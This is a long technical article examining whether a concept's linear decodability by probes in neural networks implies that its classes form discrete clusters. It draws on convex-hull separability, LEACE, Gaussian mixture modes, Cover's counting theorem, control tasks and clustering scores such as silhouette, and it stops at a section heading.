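# Whether linear decodability of a concept in a neural network requires discrete, separated clusters

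## What the question asks

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output through many steps, each of which produces a long list of numbers. Interpretability researchers, who study what those numbers represent, often test whether a linear probe, a simple statistical tool, can read a concept from them. When the probe succeeds, some researchers conclude that the network has grouped examples into separate clusters, one for those that have the property and one for those that lack it. Others think a probe can also succeed when the concept varies by degree and has no natural break.

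Sentiment, meaning whether a text is favourable or unfavourable, is a useful example. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) built short film reviews from a template in which the reviewer either thought the movie was incredible and enjoyed it, or thought it was horrible and hated it. They passed the reviews through GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, and recorded the model's internal numbers at the adjective. One of their methods was to fit a linear probe to these numbers to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones.

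Suppose a probe of this sort labels 95 per cent of new sentences correctly, and we plot each sentence as a point. The points may form two clouds with empty space between them, with the errors coming from a few sentences that fall in the wrong cloud. Or they may form one long cloud that runs from loathing through "watchable" and "quite good" to delight, with the probe's boundary across the middle. If the sentences are spread evenly along this cloud and the labels in its central tenth are random, the probe gets half of that tenth wrong and everything else right, which is also 95 per cent accuracy. We therefore can't tell from accuracy alone whether the points form separate clusters.

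The choice of sentences matters too. If a template uses only strong adjectives, none of its sentences fall in the middle of the range. The points may well leave an empty band there, which could be due to the word list rather than the network.

### Activations, layers and probes

A neural network's layers work in sequence, each taking in numbers from the one before and passing on new ones. An activation is the list of numbers the network holds at one layer while processing one input. GPT-2 small has 12 layers and holds 768 numbers at each layer for every token (a word or a piece of a word). Researchers treat these numbers as coordinates, so each activation is a point in a 768-dimensional space, and they describe activations in terms of clouds, distances and boundaries.

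A linear probe multiplies each coordinate of an activation *h* by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant *b*. This gives a score of *w*·*h* + *b*, where *w* is the list of weights. For a yes-or-no concept, the usual choice is logistic regression, which turns the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*)). The prediction is "yes" when the score is above zero. For a quantity, such as an object's position, the score is the prediction. Fitting the probe changes only *w* and *b*, not the network. The points with a score of zero form a hyperplane, a flat boundary through the space, and *w* is perpendicular to it. The score depends only on how far the activation lies along *w*.

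The term "linear classifier probe" goes back to Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). To see what each intermediate layer contributes, they trained separate classifiers on different layers and compared how well each could divide the classes.

A probe with 768 adjustable weights can fit a few hundred examples by luck. Researchers therefore fit it on one part of the data and test it on another, where the share it gets right is called its held-out accuracy. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) use this procedure in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* They run each text through a frozen Qwen2.5 language model and average the activations over its tokens at one chosen layer. One of their probes is a logistic regression on that average, with a penalty on large weights whose strength they set using separate validation data. They note that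 this test measures what sentiment information a researcher can recover, not whether the model uses it.

Chance accuracy is often too low a baseline for judging a probe. *Sentence Ambiguity, Grammaticality and Complexity Probes* (Bhattacharya, Zouhar and Bojar, 2022) gives the example of a probe that scores 65 per cent on a balanced yes-or-no task. That is better than the 50 per cent expected by chance, but it is a false positive if a classifier using word frequencies reaches 70 per cent.

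A concept is linearly decodable if a linear probe predicts it on held-out inputs clearly better than guessing. It is linearly separable if some hyperplane divides the cases without error. The 95 per cent probe above shows that sentiment is decodable, but not that it is separable.

### Three things "cluster" can mean

Statisticians have no agreed definition of a cluster. In *What are the true clusters?*, Hennig (2015) argues that they should not expect one, because people group data for different purposes, and he asks researchers to specify the "cluster concept" they have in mind. In *Cluster validation by measurement of clustering characteristics relevant to the user*, Hennig (2017) separates the properties that most clustering quality scores combine into a single number. Of these, gaps, density modes and compact groups are relevant to probes.

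A gap is a region between two labelled sets that stays empty as more inputs are added. A space that is empty only because the sample is small does not count. For example, two thin parallel strips of points, each ten units long and lying one unit apart, have a gap between them because that space stays empty however many points the strips contain.

A density mode is a peak in how thickly the points lie, separated from other peaks by sparser regions, which Hennig calls valleys. Two bell curves of equal size and width whose centres lie three standard deviations apart produce two modes, because the density midway between them falls to about two thirds of its peak height. There is no gap between the modes, though, because with enough sampling, points will appear throughout the valley.

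A compact group is a set of points much closer to one another than to the points of other sets. The two strips are not compact groups, even though there is a gap between them, because two points on the same strip are on average about 3.3 units apart and two points on different strips only about 3.6. The silhouette score, a popular measure of clustering, is based on this kind of comparison.

If points are spread evenly along a line twelve units long, with the left half labeled negative and the right half positive, two points from the same half are on average two units apart, and two points from different halves are six apart. The halves look compact by average distance, but there is no gap or dip in density between them, and only the choice of labels sets the boundary.

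A linear probe works on all of these arrangements. It divides the strips and the two halves of the line without error, and it assigns about 93 per cent of the points under the bell curves to the correct curve. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) points out that a probe can divide the data even where the density is uniform, because it uses labels. A method that searches for density peaks finds clusters only where sufficiently sparse regions separate the peaks.

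A category can be real without forming a cluster. Hennig (2015) treats male and female as a meaningful division of human beings, but notes that men's and women's answers to an attitude survey may not differ noticeably, let alone form separate clusters.

### Concepts that come in degrees

A graded concept is one whose cases shade into one another in the representation. Theories of meaning have long allowed for such concepts. *Exact semantic readout from compressed vector representations* (2026) cites two such theories, conceptual spaces and degree semantics, which treat a graded predicate such as "tall" as a region in a structured space. A threshold θ gives the yes-or-no version of the word, so a case counts as tall if its distance from the region is at most θ. In the simplest version, the word covers everything on one side of a flat boundary, which is the kind of boundary a linear probe draws.

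A yes-or-no label is weak evidence of a yes-or-no concept. To study sentence complexity, Bhattacharya and colleagues used sentences that 20 people had each rated from 1 to 7. They labeled the sentences below the average simple and the rest complex, which gave them two classes for a probe to tell apart. The researchers chose that cutoff, and the network's activations may not have a gap there. A network might also represent a smoothly varying quantity in separate clusters. The dispute is about how the activations are arranged, which can't be settled by the nature of the concept outside the network.

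A concept's values may also follow a manifold, a smooth curve or surface through the space, rather than a straight line. In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah suggests a test for this using days of the week. If a model's representation of "midnight on Tuesday" lies between those of Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence that a continuous representation joins the days.

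Writers sometimes call this sort of shading a "continuous gradient". This differs from the gradient in machine learning, which is the slope of a network's error that training uses to adjust the weights.

### The two claims in dispute

One claim is that if a linear probe can decode a concept, the concept's classes form clusters. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) make this claim in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, which examines whether language models represent physical space. They wrote prompts such as "The cup is above the table" from 61 objects and six spatial relations, recorded the activations of a Llama 3.2 model, and trained probes to recover where the objects were. They write that successful probing implies that the classes are "linearly separable and form clusters". They add that the probe's weights for a class *i* are roughly proportional to the difference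 between two averages, *w*ᵢ ∝ μᵢ − μ_rest, where μᵢ is the class mean (the average activation of the inputs with that label) and μ_rest is the mean of all the others. The probe's direction thus points toward the region that the class occupies.

They do not say which sense of "cluster" they intend. If they mean only that most members of a class lie on its side of a boundary, few would object, but then the word adds nothing to "decodable". If they mean gaps or density modes, they need an argument, and the remark about averages does not supply one, because any labelled set has a mean. On the evenly filled line of twelve units, the negative half has its mean at 3 and the positive half at 9, and the difference between these means points along the line just as it would if a gap separated the halves. Their case is mostly about directions, for instance whether "above" and "below" point opposite ways,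 and it does not depend on the sentence about clusters.

Bhattacharya and colleagues had already rejected the inference. They held that clear clustering implies high classifier accuracy but not the reverse, and they listed "no clusters and high classifier accuracy" as a possible outcome. They mainly meant clusters visible in t-SNE plots, which reduce a high-dimensional space to two dimensions, so their remark is partly a warning about relying on such plots. Their probe was also a small neural network rather than a linear one.

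Researchers most often justify linear probes with the linear representation hypothesis, which grew out of work on word vectors, where the step from "king" to "queen" turned out to be roughly the step from "man" to "woman". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) gave the hypothesis its popular form, in which a representation is linear if features, meaning properties of the input, correspond to directions in activation space. This definition does not involve clusters. Each feature *i* has a direction *W*ᵢ and a value *x*ᵢ, which can be large or small, and the activation is the sum *x*₁*W*₁ + *x*₂*W*₂ + … over all the features present. In the paper's artificial data, a feature was either absent, with value 0, or took any value between 0 and 1 with equal probability, so there was no gap between weak and strong cases. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language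 Models* (2025), explaining the idea for a general reader, describes an activation as lying "more or less far along thousands of directions". It also notes that inputs with similar features end up near one another, but they need not form separate clusters, because points along a continuous line are also near their neighbours.

Several other definitions of the hypothesis have appeared since. In a note for Anthropic, Olah acknowledges that the 2022 wording combined two ideas, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He emphasizes the second, by which he partly means that a stronger feature is the same vector scaled up. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, in which networks represent all the features they use as directions, from a weak version, in which this is true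 of some features. They propose replacing both with a statement that an experiment could refute. For a given model, layer, feature and set of inputs, the feature is linearly represented at that layer if some weights *W* and constant *b* predict it with an average error of no more than a stated tolerance ε. For a classifier, that means an accuracy of at least 1 − ε. The definition does not require particular distances between examples or empty space between them. They treat whether the model uses the feature as a separate question.

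The other disputed claim is that a concept must form clusters to be interpretable, meaning that a person can say what the representation stands for. This claim is harder to find stated outright. Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022), in *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*, come close by building clusters into their measure. They divide a network's image activations into a fixed number of groups with K-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of several centres, and then measure how well human labels predict an image's group. A high score means that the representation groups images in a way that makes sense to a person. They argue that linear probes can miss such groupings. For example, red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles may form four distinct clusters arranged so that no straight line separates red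 from blue. However, K-means can also divide a continuous cloud of points into groups, and they present their method as a complement to linear probes. They do not say that a concept without clusters is uninterpretable.

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, point out that a network can separate tigers, lions, cows and zebras perfectly even if no hyperplane divides the striped animals from the plain ones. They propose to count a concept as encoded when the space splits into a region where it is mostly present and another where it is mostly absent, provided that two close points in a high-density part of the space fall in the same region. This condition pushes the boundary into sparse areas, which matches the definition of clusters as dense areas separated by sparse ones. They describe linear separability as a special case of their definition. It does satisfy the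 requirement for two regions, but it can violate the density condition, because a hyperplane through a dense part of a single cloud leaves close neighbours on opposite sides. Applied strictly, the condition would exclude a sentiment direction that varies smoothly from bad to good, even if a probe could read it well.

The inference that a linearly decodable concept forms discrete clusters is logically independent of the requirement that an interpretable concept do so. Someone can reject the inference and keep the requirement, in which case a successful probe shows that a concept is readable but not that it is interpretable. It is also possible to accept the inference and drop the requirement, regarding the clusters as a by-product of whatever makes the concept readable. Someone who rejects both can count a direction with no breaks along it as an interpretable representation.

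## What a linear readout requires of the data

A linear probe can separate two classes without error only if their convex hulls do not overlap, and it can do better than chance whenever the classes have different means. Neither condition requires the classes to form compact groups or to have a gap or a dip in density between them.

### Perfect separation

The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region that contains the points and every straight segment between any two points in the region. In a plane, it is the area enclosed by a rubber band stretched around the points. Two finite sets are linearly separable exactly when their convex hulls share no points.

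To see why, suppose the hulls of classes A and B share a point. That point is a weighted average of points in A and also of points in B. A probe's score, *w*·*h* + *b*, at a weighted average of points is the weighted average of their scores, with the same weights. No probe can score all of A above zero and all of B below zero, because the shared point's score would then have to be both above and below zero. If the hulls are disjoint, we can take the closest pair of points, one from each hull, and place the boundary midway between them, perpendicular to the line that joins them. If either hull crossed that boundary, it would contain a point closer to the other hull than the pair we chose.

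*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the type it covers, a neuron is active wherever a linear score is above zero, so it draws the same kind of boundary as a probe. The condition for infinite sets is slightly stricter, since the concept's hull must not touch the edge of the other hull. If it did touch, the neuron would also fire for some points in the other hull, because a score that is above zero at one point is also above zero at nearby points. This hardly matters for a probe, because points exactly on the boundary have probability zero.

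A single mislabelled sentence can violate this condition. If its representation lies deep inside the other class, the convex hulls overlap, even if a probe classifies every other sentence correctly.

### Better than guessing

Most probes make some errors, so it is more useful to know when a probe can predict a label at all than when it can do so without error. Training a probe minimises a loss, which is a penalty for wrong or uncertain predictions. The usual losses, including logistic loss and squared error, are convex, so the penalty for an average of several scores is never higher than the average of their penalties. The baseline is the constant predictor with the lowest loss, which gives every input the same score.

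Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, studied how to delete a concept from a network's activations so that no linear predictor can recover it, while changing the activations as little as possible. They proved that no linear predictor beats the best constant predictor under any convex loss exactly when the classes have the same mean activation. If the means differ, a logistic probe can beat the constant predictor.

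One direction of the proof assumes that the classes have equal means. Replacing each activation with its class mean does not raise the average penalty, because the penalty is convex and the linear score at the class mean equals the average score in the class. Since the means are equal, this replacement puts all the inputs at the same point, so the probe gives them all the same score. The original probe therefore did no better than some constant score.

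For the other direction, suppose a logistic probe starts at the best constant prediction, with its weights at zero and *b* chosen so that it outputs *p*, the share of positive examples. The slope of the average loss with respect to the weights is then *p*(1 − *p*)(μ₀ − μ₁), where μ₁ is the mean of the positive class and μ₀ the mean of the negative class. If the means differ, this slope isn't zero, and moving the weights slightly in the direction μ₁ − μ₀ lowers the loss. That direction depends only on the two means, not on how the points are otherwise arranged. This helps explain why Tehenan and colleagues could describe probe weights as roughly proportional to a difference between means.

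The mean activations of two classes of text are very unlikely to be exactly equal in all 768 dimensions, so almost any property related to the input is decodable to some tiny degree. The definition of "decodable" therefore has to require predictions clearly better than guessing. The result also applies to quantities. Belrose and colleagues note that least-squares regression predicts a quantity better than a constant does exactly when the quantity has nonzero covariance with some coordinate of the activation. A smoothly rising rating can meet this condition as well as a yes-or-no label can.

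They tested the theorem on BERT, an early Google language model, using short biographies labelled by gender and profession. After they equalised the mean activations for men and women, logistic regression could no longer predict gender better than chance. A classifier for profession was still right 77.3 per cent of the time, compared with 79.3 per cent before. In another test, they erased 18 part-of-speech tags by removing 17 dimensions. An older method, which repeatedly trains a probe and deletes the direction it uses, removed 360 dimensions and still left the tags partly decodable. The linear readout depended on differences between averages, whether the activations formed distinct groups or varied gradually.

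Accuracy is an exception, because it is not a convex loss. Suppose activations have a single coordinate. Class A lies at −1 with probability 2/3 and at +2 with probability 1/3. Class B is its mirror image, at +1 with probability 2/3 and at −2 with probability 1/3. Both means are zero, so a logistic regression trained on equal numbers of each class learns a weight of zero and outputs one half for every input. Yet a threshold at 0 that labels negative values A and positive values B is right 67 per cent of the time. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but logistic loss penalises mistakes farther from the boundary more, which here cancels the gain from the two thirds of points on the correct side.

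Ranking measures are an exception too. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. In the example, a point from B lies above a point from A in four of nine pairs, so the coordinate ranks the classes slightly worse than chance, even though the threshold is right two thirds of the time. He, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a linear score can still be informative by this measure when the class means are equal. With equal means, though, the best-fitting logistic probe outputs a constant, so its AUROC on the training data is exactly 0.5.

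Whether a concept is decodable depends on the set of inputs as well as on the network. He et al. applied the *LEACE* method to embeddings (the activations a network outputs as its summary of an input) of chest radiographs, to hide whether the patient had a chest tube. They could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. Chest tubes and the diagnosis often go together, and equalising the mean embeddings of patients with and without a tube over the whole dataset did not equalise them within each diagnosis.

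### Readable classes without clusters

A linear readout can separate two classes perfectly even when there is no gap between them. Suppose points evenly fill a line twelve units long, with one half labelled negative and the other positive. If we widen that line into a strip one unit across, the convex hulls of the two halves meet only along the cut between them, and as we sample more points, some keep falling very close to the cut on both sides.

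Real activations are rarely uniform, so bell curves (Gaussian distributions) are a fairer test. Suppose two classes of equal size follow bell curves of equal width, with means two standard deviations apart. The best linear rule puts its threshold halfway between the means and is right 84 per cent of the time, yet the combined distribution has only one peak, at that midpoint. *Maximum Number of Modes of Gaussian Mixtures* (Améndola, Engström and Haase, 2017) gives the exact condition, known since the 1950s and 1960s: such a mixture has a single peak if and only if the means are at most two standard deviations apart. This is because a bell curve bends downward within one standard deviation of its mean and upward beyond that. When the means are two standard deviations apart, both curves switch at the midpoint, so the combined curve has zero curvature there. When the means are further apart,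 both curves bend upward at the midpoint, so the combined curve dips there.

A linear readout can be even more accurate for a rare concept while the data still have only one peak. Améndola and colleagues quote the condition that, if one class supplies a share α of the points, the distribution has a single peak as long as the means are no further apart than 2σ√(1 + |log α − log(1 − α)|/2), where σ is the standard deviation. For a concept present in one input out of ten, this limit is about 2.9 standard deviations. At that distance, a threshold halfway between the means gets 93 per cent of each class right, although the rare class is only a shoulder on the common one.

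The condition for a single peak is the same in high dimensions if the two classes have the same covariance. In *The topography of multivariate normal mixtures*, Ray and Lindsay show that all the peaks of such a mixture lie on the line segment between the two class means. The distance between the means is measured in standard deviations after rescaling the space so that the spread is equal in all directions.

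The difference between classes can also be spread across many coordinates, making it too small to notice in a plot of any one. Suppose 768 independent coordinates each have class means 0.072 standard deviations apart. Each coordinate alone predicts the label with about 51 per cent accuracy. Together they separate the classes by two standard deviations, so a probe that uses them all reaches 84 per cent accuracy, even though the data form a single cloud with one peak.

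If the classes have different spreads, the peaks in the data may not match the classes. Améndola and colleagues give an example with two elongated bell-shaped clouds in the plane, centred at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and stretched at right angles to each other. Their mixture has a third peak near the origin, where the two clouds cross, so counting peaks would overestimate the number of concepts. A straight line still assigns about 83 per cent of the points to the correct cloud.

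### Clusters that a linear probe cannot read

Tight clusters do not guarantee a linear readout either, as in the red and blue squares and circles that Laina and colleagues describe. When four equal clusters sit at the corners of a square, with each colour on one diagonal, the arrangement is called XOR, after the logical operation "one or the other but not both". The convex hulls of the two colours cross at the centre of the square, so no line separates them. The class means also coincide there, and logistic regression does no better than a constant prediction. A line that cuts off one corner classifies 75 per cent of the points correctly, so this is another case where accuracy and convex losses rank linear classifiers differently.

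A simpler example of failure is three equal-sized clusters on a line, such as negative, neutral and positive reviews. A linear probe can perfectly separate the negative or the positive reviews from the rest, but not the neutral ones, because they lie inside the convex hull of the other two groups. The best single threshold for detecting neutral reviews is right for two thirds of all the reviews, which is no better than always answering "not neutral".

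Several linear boundaries together can solve both problems. Two thresholds enclose the neutral reviews, and two parallel lines enclose one diagonal of the XOR square. Zhang and colleagues prove that a finite set of neurons, all of which must be active at once, can pick out a concept if and only if the concept's convex hull contains no point outside the concept and no limit of such points. This condition is weaker than the one for a single boundary because it allows the convex hull of the points outside the concept to contain the concept.

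Both failures also depend on the clusters being lined up. If the line of reviews bends into an arc, one straight cut can separate the middle cluster from the ends. More generally, a hyperplane can divide tight clusters into any two groups if the space has at least as many dimensions as there are clusters and the cluster centres have no special alignment. In 768 dimensions, a few dozen tight clusters will usually be linearly readable under any labelling, so clusters are often sufficient in practice, though not necessary.

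### The argument from finite samples

The best formal case for the opposite view comes from topology, the study of how shapes connect. In *Latent Space Topology Evolution in Multilayer Perceptrons*, Paluzo-Hidalgo (2025) draws a ball around each activation and links two activations if their balls overlap. The full construction, called a nerve, also records overlaps among three or more balls. He proves that if two classes are linearly separable, the balls can be chosen so that the classes fall in separate connected components. If "cluster" means a connected component, this appears to prove that separable classes form clusters.

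The proof uses the fact that every point lies some distance from the separating hyperplane. If the radius of each point's ball is smaller than that point's distance from the hyperplane, no ball crosses to the other side, so no link can join the two classes.

But the size of each ball depends on where the points and the boundary are. If the balls are chosen after seeing the data, they can disconnect any two finite sets that share no points. The smallest distance between a point in one set and a point in the other is greater than zero, and balls with a radius below half that distance never link the sets. This also works for the XOR square and for labels assigned by coin toss, so it shows nothing particular about linearly separable classes. The balls also don't show that each class is connected, since very small balls leave every point in its own component.

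A fairer test fixes the size of the balls and then adds more points. With 100 points scattered at random over the strip, the gap between the last negative point and the first positive one averages about 0.24 units. With 10,000 points, it averages about 0.0024 units, so balls of any fixed size will eventually link the two halves. But if an empty unit of space separates two strips, balls with a radius below half a unit never link them, however many points there are.

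In high dimension, a finite sample can look full of gaps even when it comes from a single continuous cloud. If the points come from one Gaussian with a standard deviation of one in each of 768 dimensions, two of them typically lie about 39 units apart. Balls of radius 15 around a thousand such points would almost certainly not touch, however the points were labelled. Paluzo-Hidalgo also tracks connected components as the balls grow. This method gives better evidence than the proposition does, because a division between classes that lasts over a wide range of radii is more likely to be a real gap. That range still has to be compared with the distances between points within each class.

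### Why training accuracy proves little

A probe can also separate its training data perfectly when the labels mean nothing. Thomas Cover, then at the Stanford Research Institute, worked out how often this happens. In a report for the US Air Force, Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted the ways in which a linear boundary can divide *N* points into two classes. He published the better-known version of the theorem in 1965. If the boundary has *d* adjustable weights, including the constant, the number is

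C(*N*, *d*) = 2 × [(*N*−1 choose 0) + (*N*−1 choose 1) + … + (*N*−1 choose *d*−1)]

out of 2^*N* possible labellings. The only condition is that the points are in general position, which rules out special alignments such as three points on one line in a plane.

*Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) derives the formula in a page by adding the points one at a time. Each separable labelling of the existing points produces two new labellings if some separating hyperplane can pass through the new point, because shifting that hyperplane slightly either way puts the point in either class. Otherwise, it produces only one. Forcing a hyperplane through a given point removes one adjustable weight, so the number of labellings that produce two is C(*N*, *d*−1). Hence C(*N*+1, *d*) = C(*N*, *d*) + C(*N*, *d*−1), and repeating this step gives the formula.

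For four points in a plane, where a line has three adjustable weights, the formula gives 14 linearly separable labellings out of 16. This matches the corners of a square, where a line can separate every labelling except the two versions of XOR.

A probe on GPT-2 small's 768 coordinates has 769 weights. With up to 769 examples in general position, it can fit every possible labelling without error. It can fit more than 99.9 per cent of labellings at 1,400 examples, exactly half at 1,538, and fewer than one in ten thousand at 1,700. Cover described this as a capacity of two random patterns per adjustable weight. He noted that he had left out "bunching according to category", so the count is a baseline for labels unrelated to the positions of the points. Perfect accuracy on a few hundred training examples is no evidence of clusters, or even that the network represents the concept.

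Cover also defined a new point as ambiguous if, among the hyperplanes that separate the training data, some put it in one class and some in the other. For random labels in high dimension, almost every new point is ambiguous until the number of examples exceeds twice the number of weights. At ten examples per weight, about one new point in nine is still ambiguous.

Single examples are even easier to separate. Gorban, Grechuk and colleagues (2021), in *High-dimensional separability for one- and few-shot learning*, describe theorems under which a simple linear rule can separate each point from all the others, even when the number of points grows exponentially with the dimension. In the bell-shaped cloud in 768 dimensions, for example, we can score each point *y* by *x*·*y*, where *x* is one chosen point. The point *x* itself scores about 768, while the others score around zero with a standard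 deviation of about 28. A threshold at 384 is therefore about 14 standard deviations above the others' mean. Clustering is an obstacle to this kind of separation. The theorems assume that the data contain no extremely dense lumps, and Gorban and colleagues had to prove new ones for data with many tight clusters.

### Held-out data and control tasks

Testing a probe on new examples removes most of this problem. If each example's label is random, even a probe with perfect training accuracy gets only about half of new yes-or-no cases right. Held-out accuracy well above that means the relation between activations and labels extends beyond the training examples. Random, untrained feature maps can also make a concept linearly decodable, so high held-out accuracy does not mean the network learned the concept during training.

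However, held-out sentences share many words with the training sentences, so a probe may succeed by memorising a label for each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well probes can do this. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech (one of 45 tags) from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. For comparison, they made a control task by assigning a random tag to each word in the vocabulary and using that tag for every occurrence of the word. A probe can do well on this task only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

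| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the small neural network is much better at memorising. Hewitt and Liang found that narrowing the gap between training and test accuracy is not enough to make a probe selective. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, did not consistently help neural-network probes. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked better, raising selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task.

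The control task assigns words to classes at random, yet the linear probe predicts the classes on held-out text with 71.2 per cent accuracy, far better than guessing. The occurrences of any one word may well lie close together, so the data could contain many small clusters, one for each word. Each class would then be spread across a random set of these clusters rather than forming a cluster of its own.

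Other researchers have questioned what control tasks measure. Pimentel and colleagues, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), note that a lookup table with no learned weights solves them almost perfectly. It returns the tag that each word had in training and, for unseen words, the most common tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption that accuracy on a control task reflects only the probe's own capacity. In its experiments, control accuracy fell substantially for all three kinds of probe when a randomly initialised language model replaced the trained one. Control accuracy therefore also depends on how easily a probe can recover a word's identity from the activations. A low selectivity score may mean that the probe is too flexible, or that the network keeps word identities in an accessible form. Researchers still use control tasks as a baseline,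 and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends them for judging whether high accuracy reflects the representation.

A probe can be very selective even when the data have no clusters. Suppose a large vocabulary is spread evenly, without gaps, along a line from hostile words to admiring ones. A single threshold separates "favourable" from "unfavourable" words without error. If every word gets a random label instead, the best threshold is right only slightly more than half the time. Selectivity, the difference between these two accuracies, is then close to 50 points, which is about the highest possible for a balanced yes-or-no task.

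## What cluster measures can and cannot detect

A probe's accuracy does not show whether a concept's classes form clusters, so researchers often compute a clustering score on the same activations. The most common scores compare distances between points, and they can be high even when the points form an unbroken line. They can also be close to zero for two distinct clusters, because distances in a space with thousands of dimensions can depend almost entirely on things other than the concept.

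### How the measures work

The silhouette score starts from individual points. For a point *i*, let *a*ᵢ be its mean distance to the other points in its own group, and *b*ᵢ its mean distance to the points in the nearest other group. The point's silhouette is

*s*ᵢ = (*b*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ) / max(*a*ᵢ, *b*ᵢ)

and the score for the data set is the average over all points. It is near 1 if points lie much closer to their own group than to any other, near 0 if the two distances are about equal, and negative if points tend to lie closer to another group. A common rule of thumb treats an average above 0.5 as reasonable clustering and one above 0.7 as strong.

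The Davies-Bouldin index compares the spread of groups around their centres with the distances between those centres. In the notation of *Deep Clustering Evaluation* (2024), δₖ is the spread of group *k*, measured as the average distance from its points to its centre, and Δₖₗ is the distance between the centres of groups *k* and *l*. For each group *k*, we find the largest value of (δₖ + δₗ)/Δₖₗ over all other groups *l*. The index is the average of these values, and lower is better. With only two groups, the index is the sum of their spreads divided by the distance between their centres.

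Both measures test for compact groups, not for empty space or a dip in density. The two parallel strips described earlier have a silhouette of only about 0.08 despite the gap between them. The Dunn index comes closer to testing for a gap. *Composite Silhouette* (2026) describes it as the smallest distance between points in different groups, divided by the largest distance between points in the same group. The paper also notes that the silhouette is sensitive to the groups' shape and to differences in their density and especially their size.

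Density-peak clustering tests for density modes, and it does so without labels. The algorithm estimates how densely the data lie around each point, then picks out points that are dense and far from any denser point. These are the peaks. Every other point joins the group of its nearest denser neighbour, so the borders between groups run along the valleys. Researchers then compare the groups with human labels using the adjusted Rand index (ARI). This looks at every pair of points and finds the share *R* on which the two groupings agree, either by putting the pair together or by keeping it apart. If *E* is the share expected from random groupings with the same group sizes, then

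ARI = (*R* − *E*) / (1 − *E*).

An ARI of 1 means the groupings are identical, and 0 means they agree no more than expected by chance. A low value can mean either that the activations have no separate peaks or that the peaks correspond to something else, such as the topic of the text.

Researchers studying a concept usually compute the silhouette on groups defined by human labels. Rautenstrauch and Ohler (2025) explain in *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking* that the measure was developed to judge groups that an algorithm had found within a single representation of the data. Biologists later applied it to labelled cell types and compared the results across representations. In Rautenstrauch and Ohler's simulations, two representations could separate the cell types equally well and still receive different scores, because one had tighter groups. Very different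 arrangements could also receive identical scores. Interpretability researchers face the same problem when they compare a concept's silhouette across layers or models.

### Two clusters with a score near zero

Suppose that activations have 4,096 coordinates, as in some language models. Two equally common classes each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and their means lie 6 units apart. The ideal linear rule projects each point onto the line through the two means and places its threshold halfway between them, 3 standard deviations from each. This rule classifies 99.87 per cent of points correctly.

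The squared distance between two points is the sum of their squared differences in all 4,096 coordinates. Within a class, each squared difference averages 2, so the sum averages 8,192 and a typical distance is √8,192, or about 90.5. For points from different classes, the separation between the means adds 6² = 36 to the sum, for a distance of √8,228, or about 90.7. The silhouette is therefore about 0.2/90.7, or 0.002.

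The Davies-Bouldin index is just as poor. Wang (2020), in *Remarks on Optimal Scores for Speaker Recognition*, uses the Gaussian annulus theorem, under which nearly all of a Gaussian cloud in *d* dimensions lies in a thin shell at a radius of √*d* standard deviations. Here that radius is 64 standard deviations and the cluster centers are 6 apart, so the index is (64 + 64)/6, or about 21.

Yet the two clusters are easy to see when the data are projected onto the line through their means. The density along that line has two peaks, and midway between them it falls to about 2 per cent of its peak height. The other 4,095 directions account for almost all of the distance between any two points but carry no information about their class.

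A probe can find the right direction from a modest number of examples. The simplest method uses the difference between the class means as the probe's weights. Without estimation error, the squared length of the weight vector would be 36. With *n* examples per class, errors in the two means add about 8,192/*n*. The expected accuracy on new data is roughly Φ(18/√(36 + 8,192/*n*)), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution below the point *z* standard deviations above its mean. This is about 95 per cent with 100 examples per class and 99.7 per cent with 1,000.

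The Dunn index does not help here. With 1,000 points per class, the closest points from different classes are about 86 units apart and the most distant points within a class about 95, so the index is about 0.9. It would also be about 0.9 if the data formed a single cloud and we assigned the labels at random. The two strips, which do have a gap, score only 0.1.

High dimensionality alone does not cause this failure. In *How I learned to stop worrying and love the curse of dimensionality*, Powell (2022) tested 24 clustering measures on simulated data with 5 to 350 dimensions. He compared each measure's value at the correct number of clusters with its values at one cluster more and one fewer. When the data formed well-separated bell-shaped groups, this contrast held steady or improved with dimension for all but one measure. In his analysis, though, the squared distance between group centres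 grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. If the two class means in the example above differed by 6 in every coordinate, the silhouette would be about 0.77 regardless of the number of coordinates.

*Benchmarking of Clustering Validity Measures Revisited* (2025) reports that adding dimensions at first improves the measures' agreement with the true labels, then reduces it. It conjectures that the new dimensions are informative, but that shrinking contrast between distances eventually outweighs the benefit. Whether the measures detect a concept in a network depends on how much of the total variation between activations the concept accounts for. Sentiment, for example, may account for only a small share, because activations also represent topic, grammar, position and much else.

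### An unbroken line with a high score

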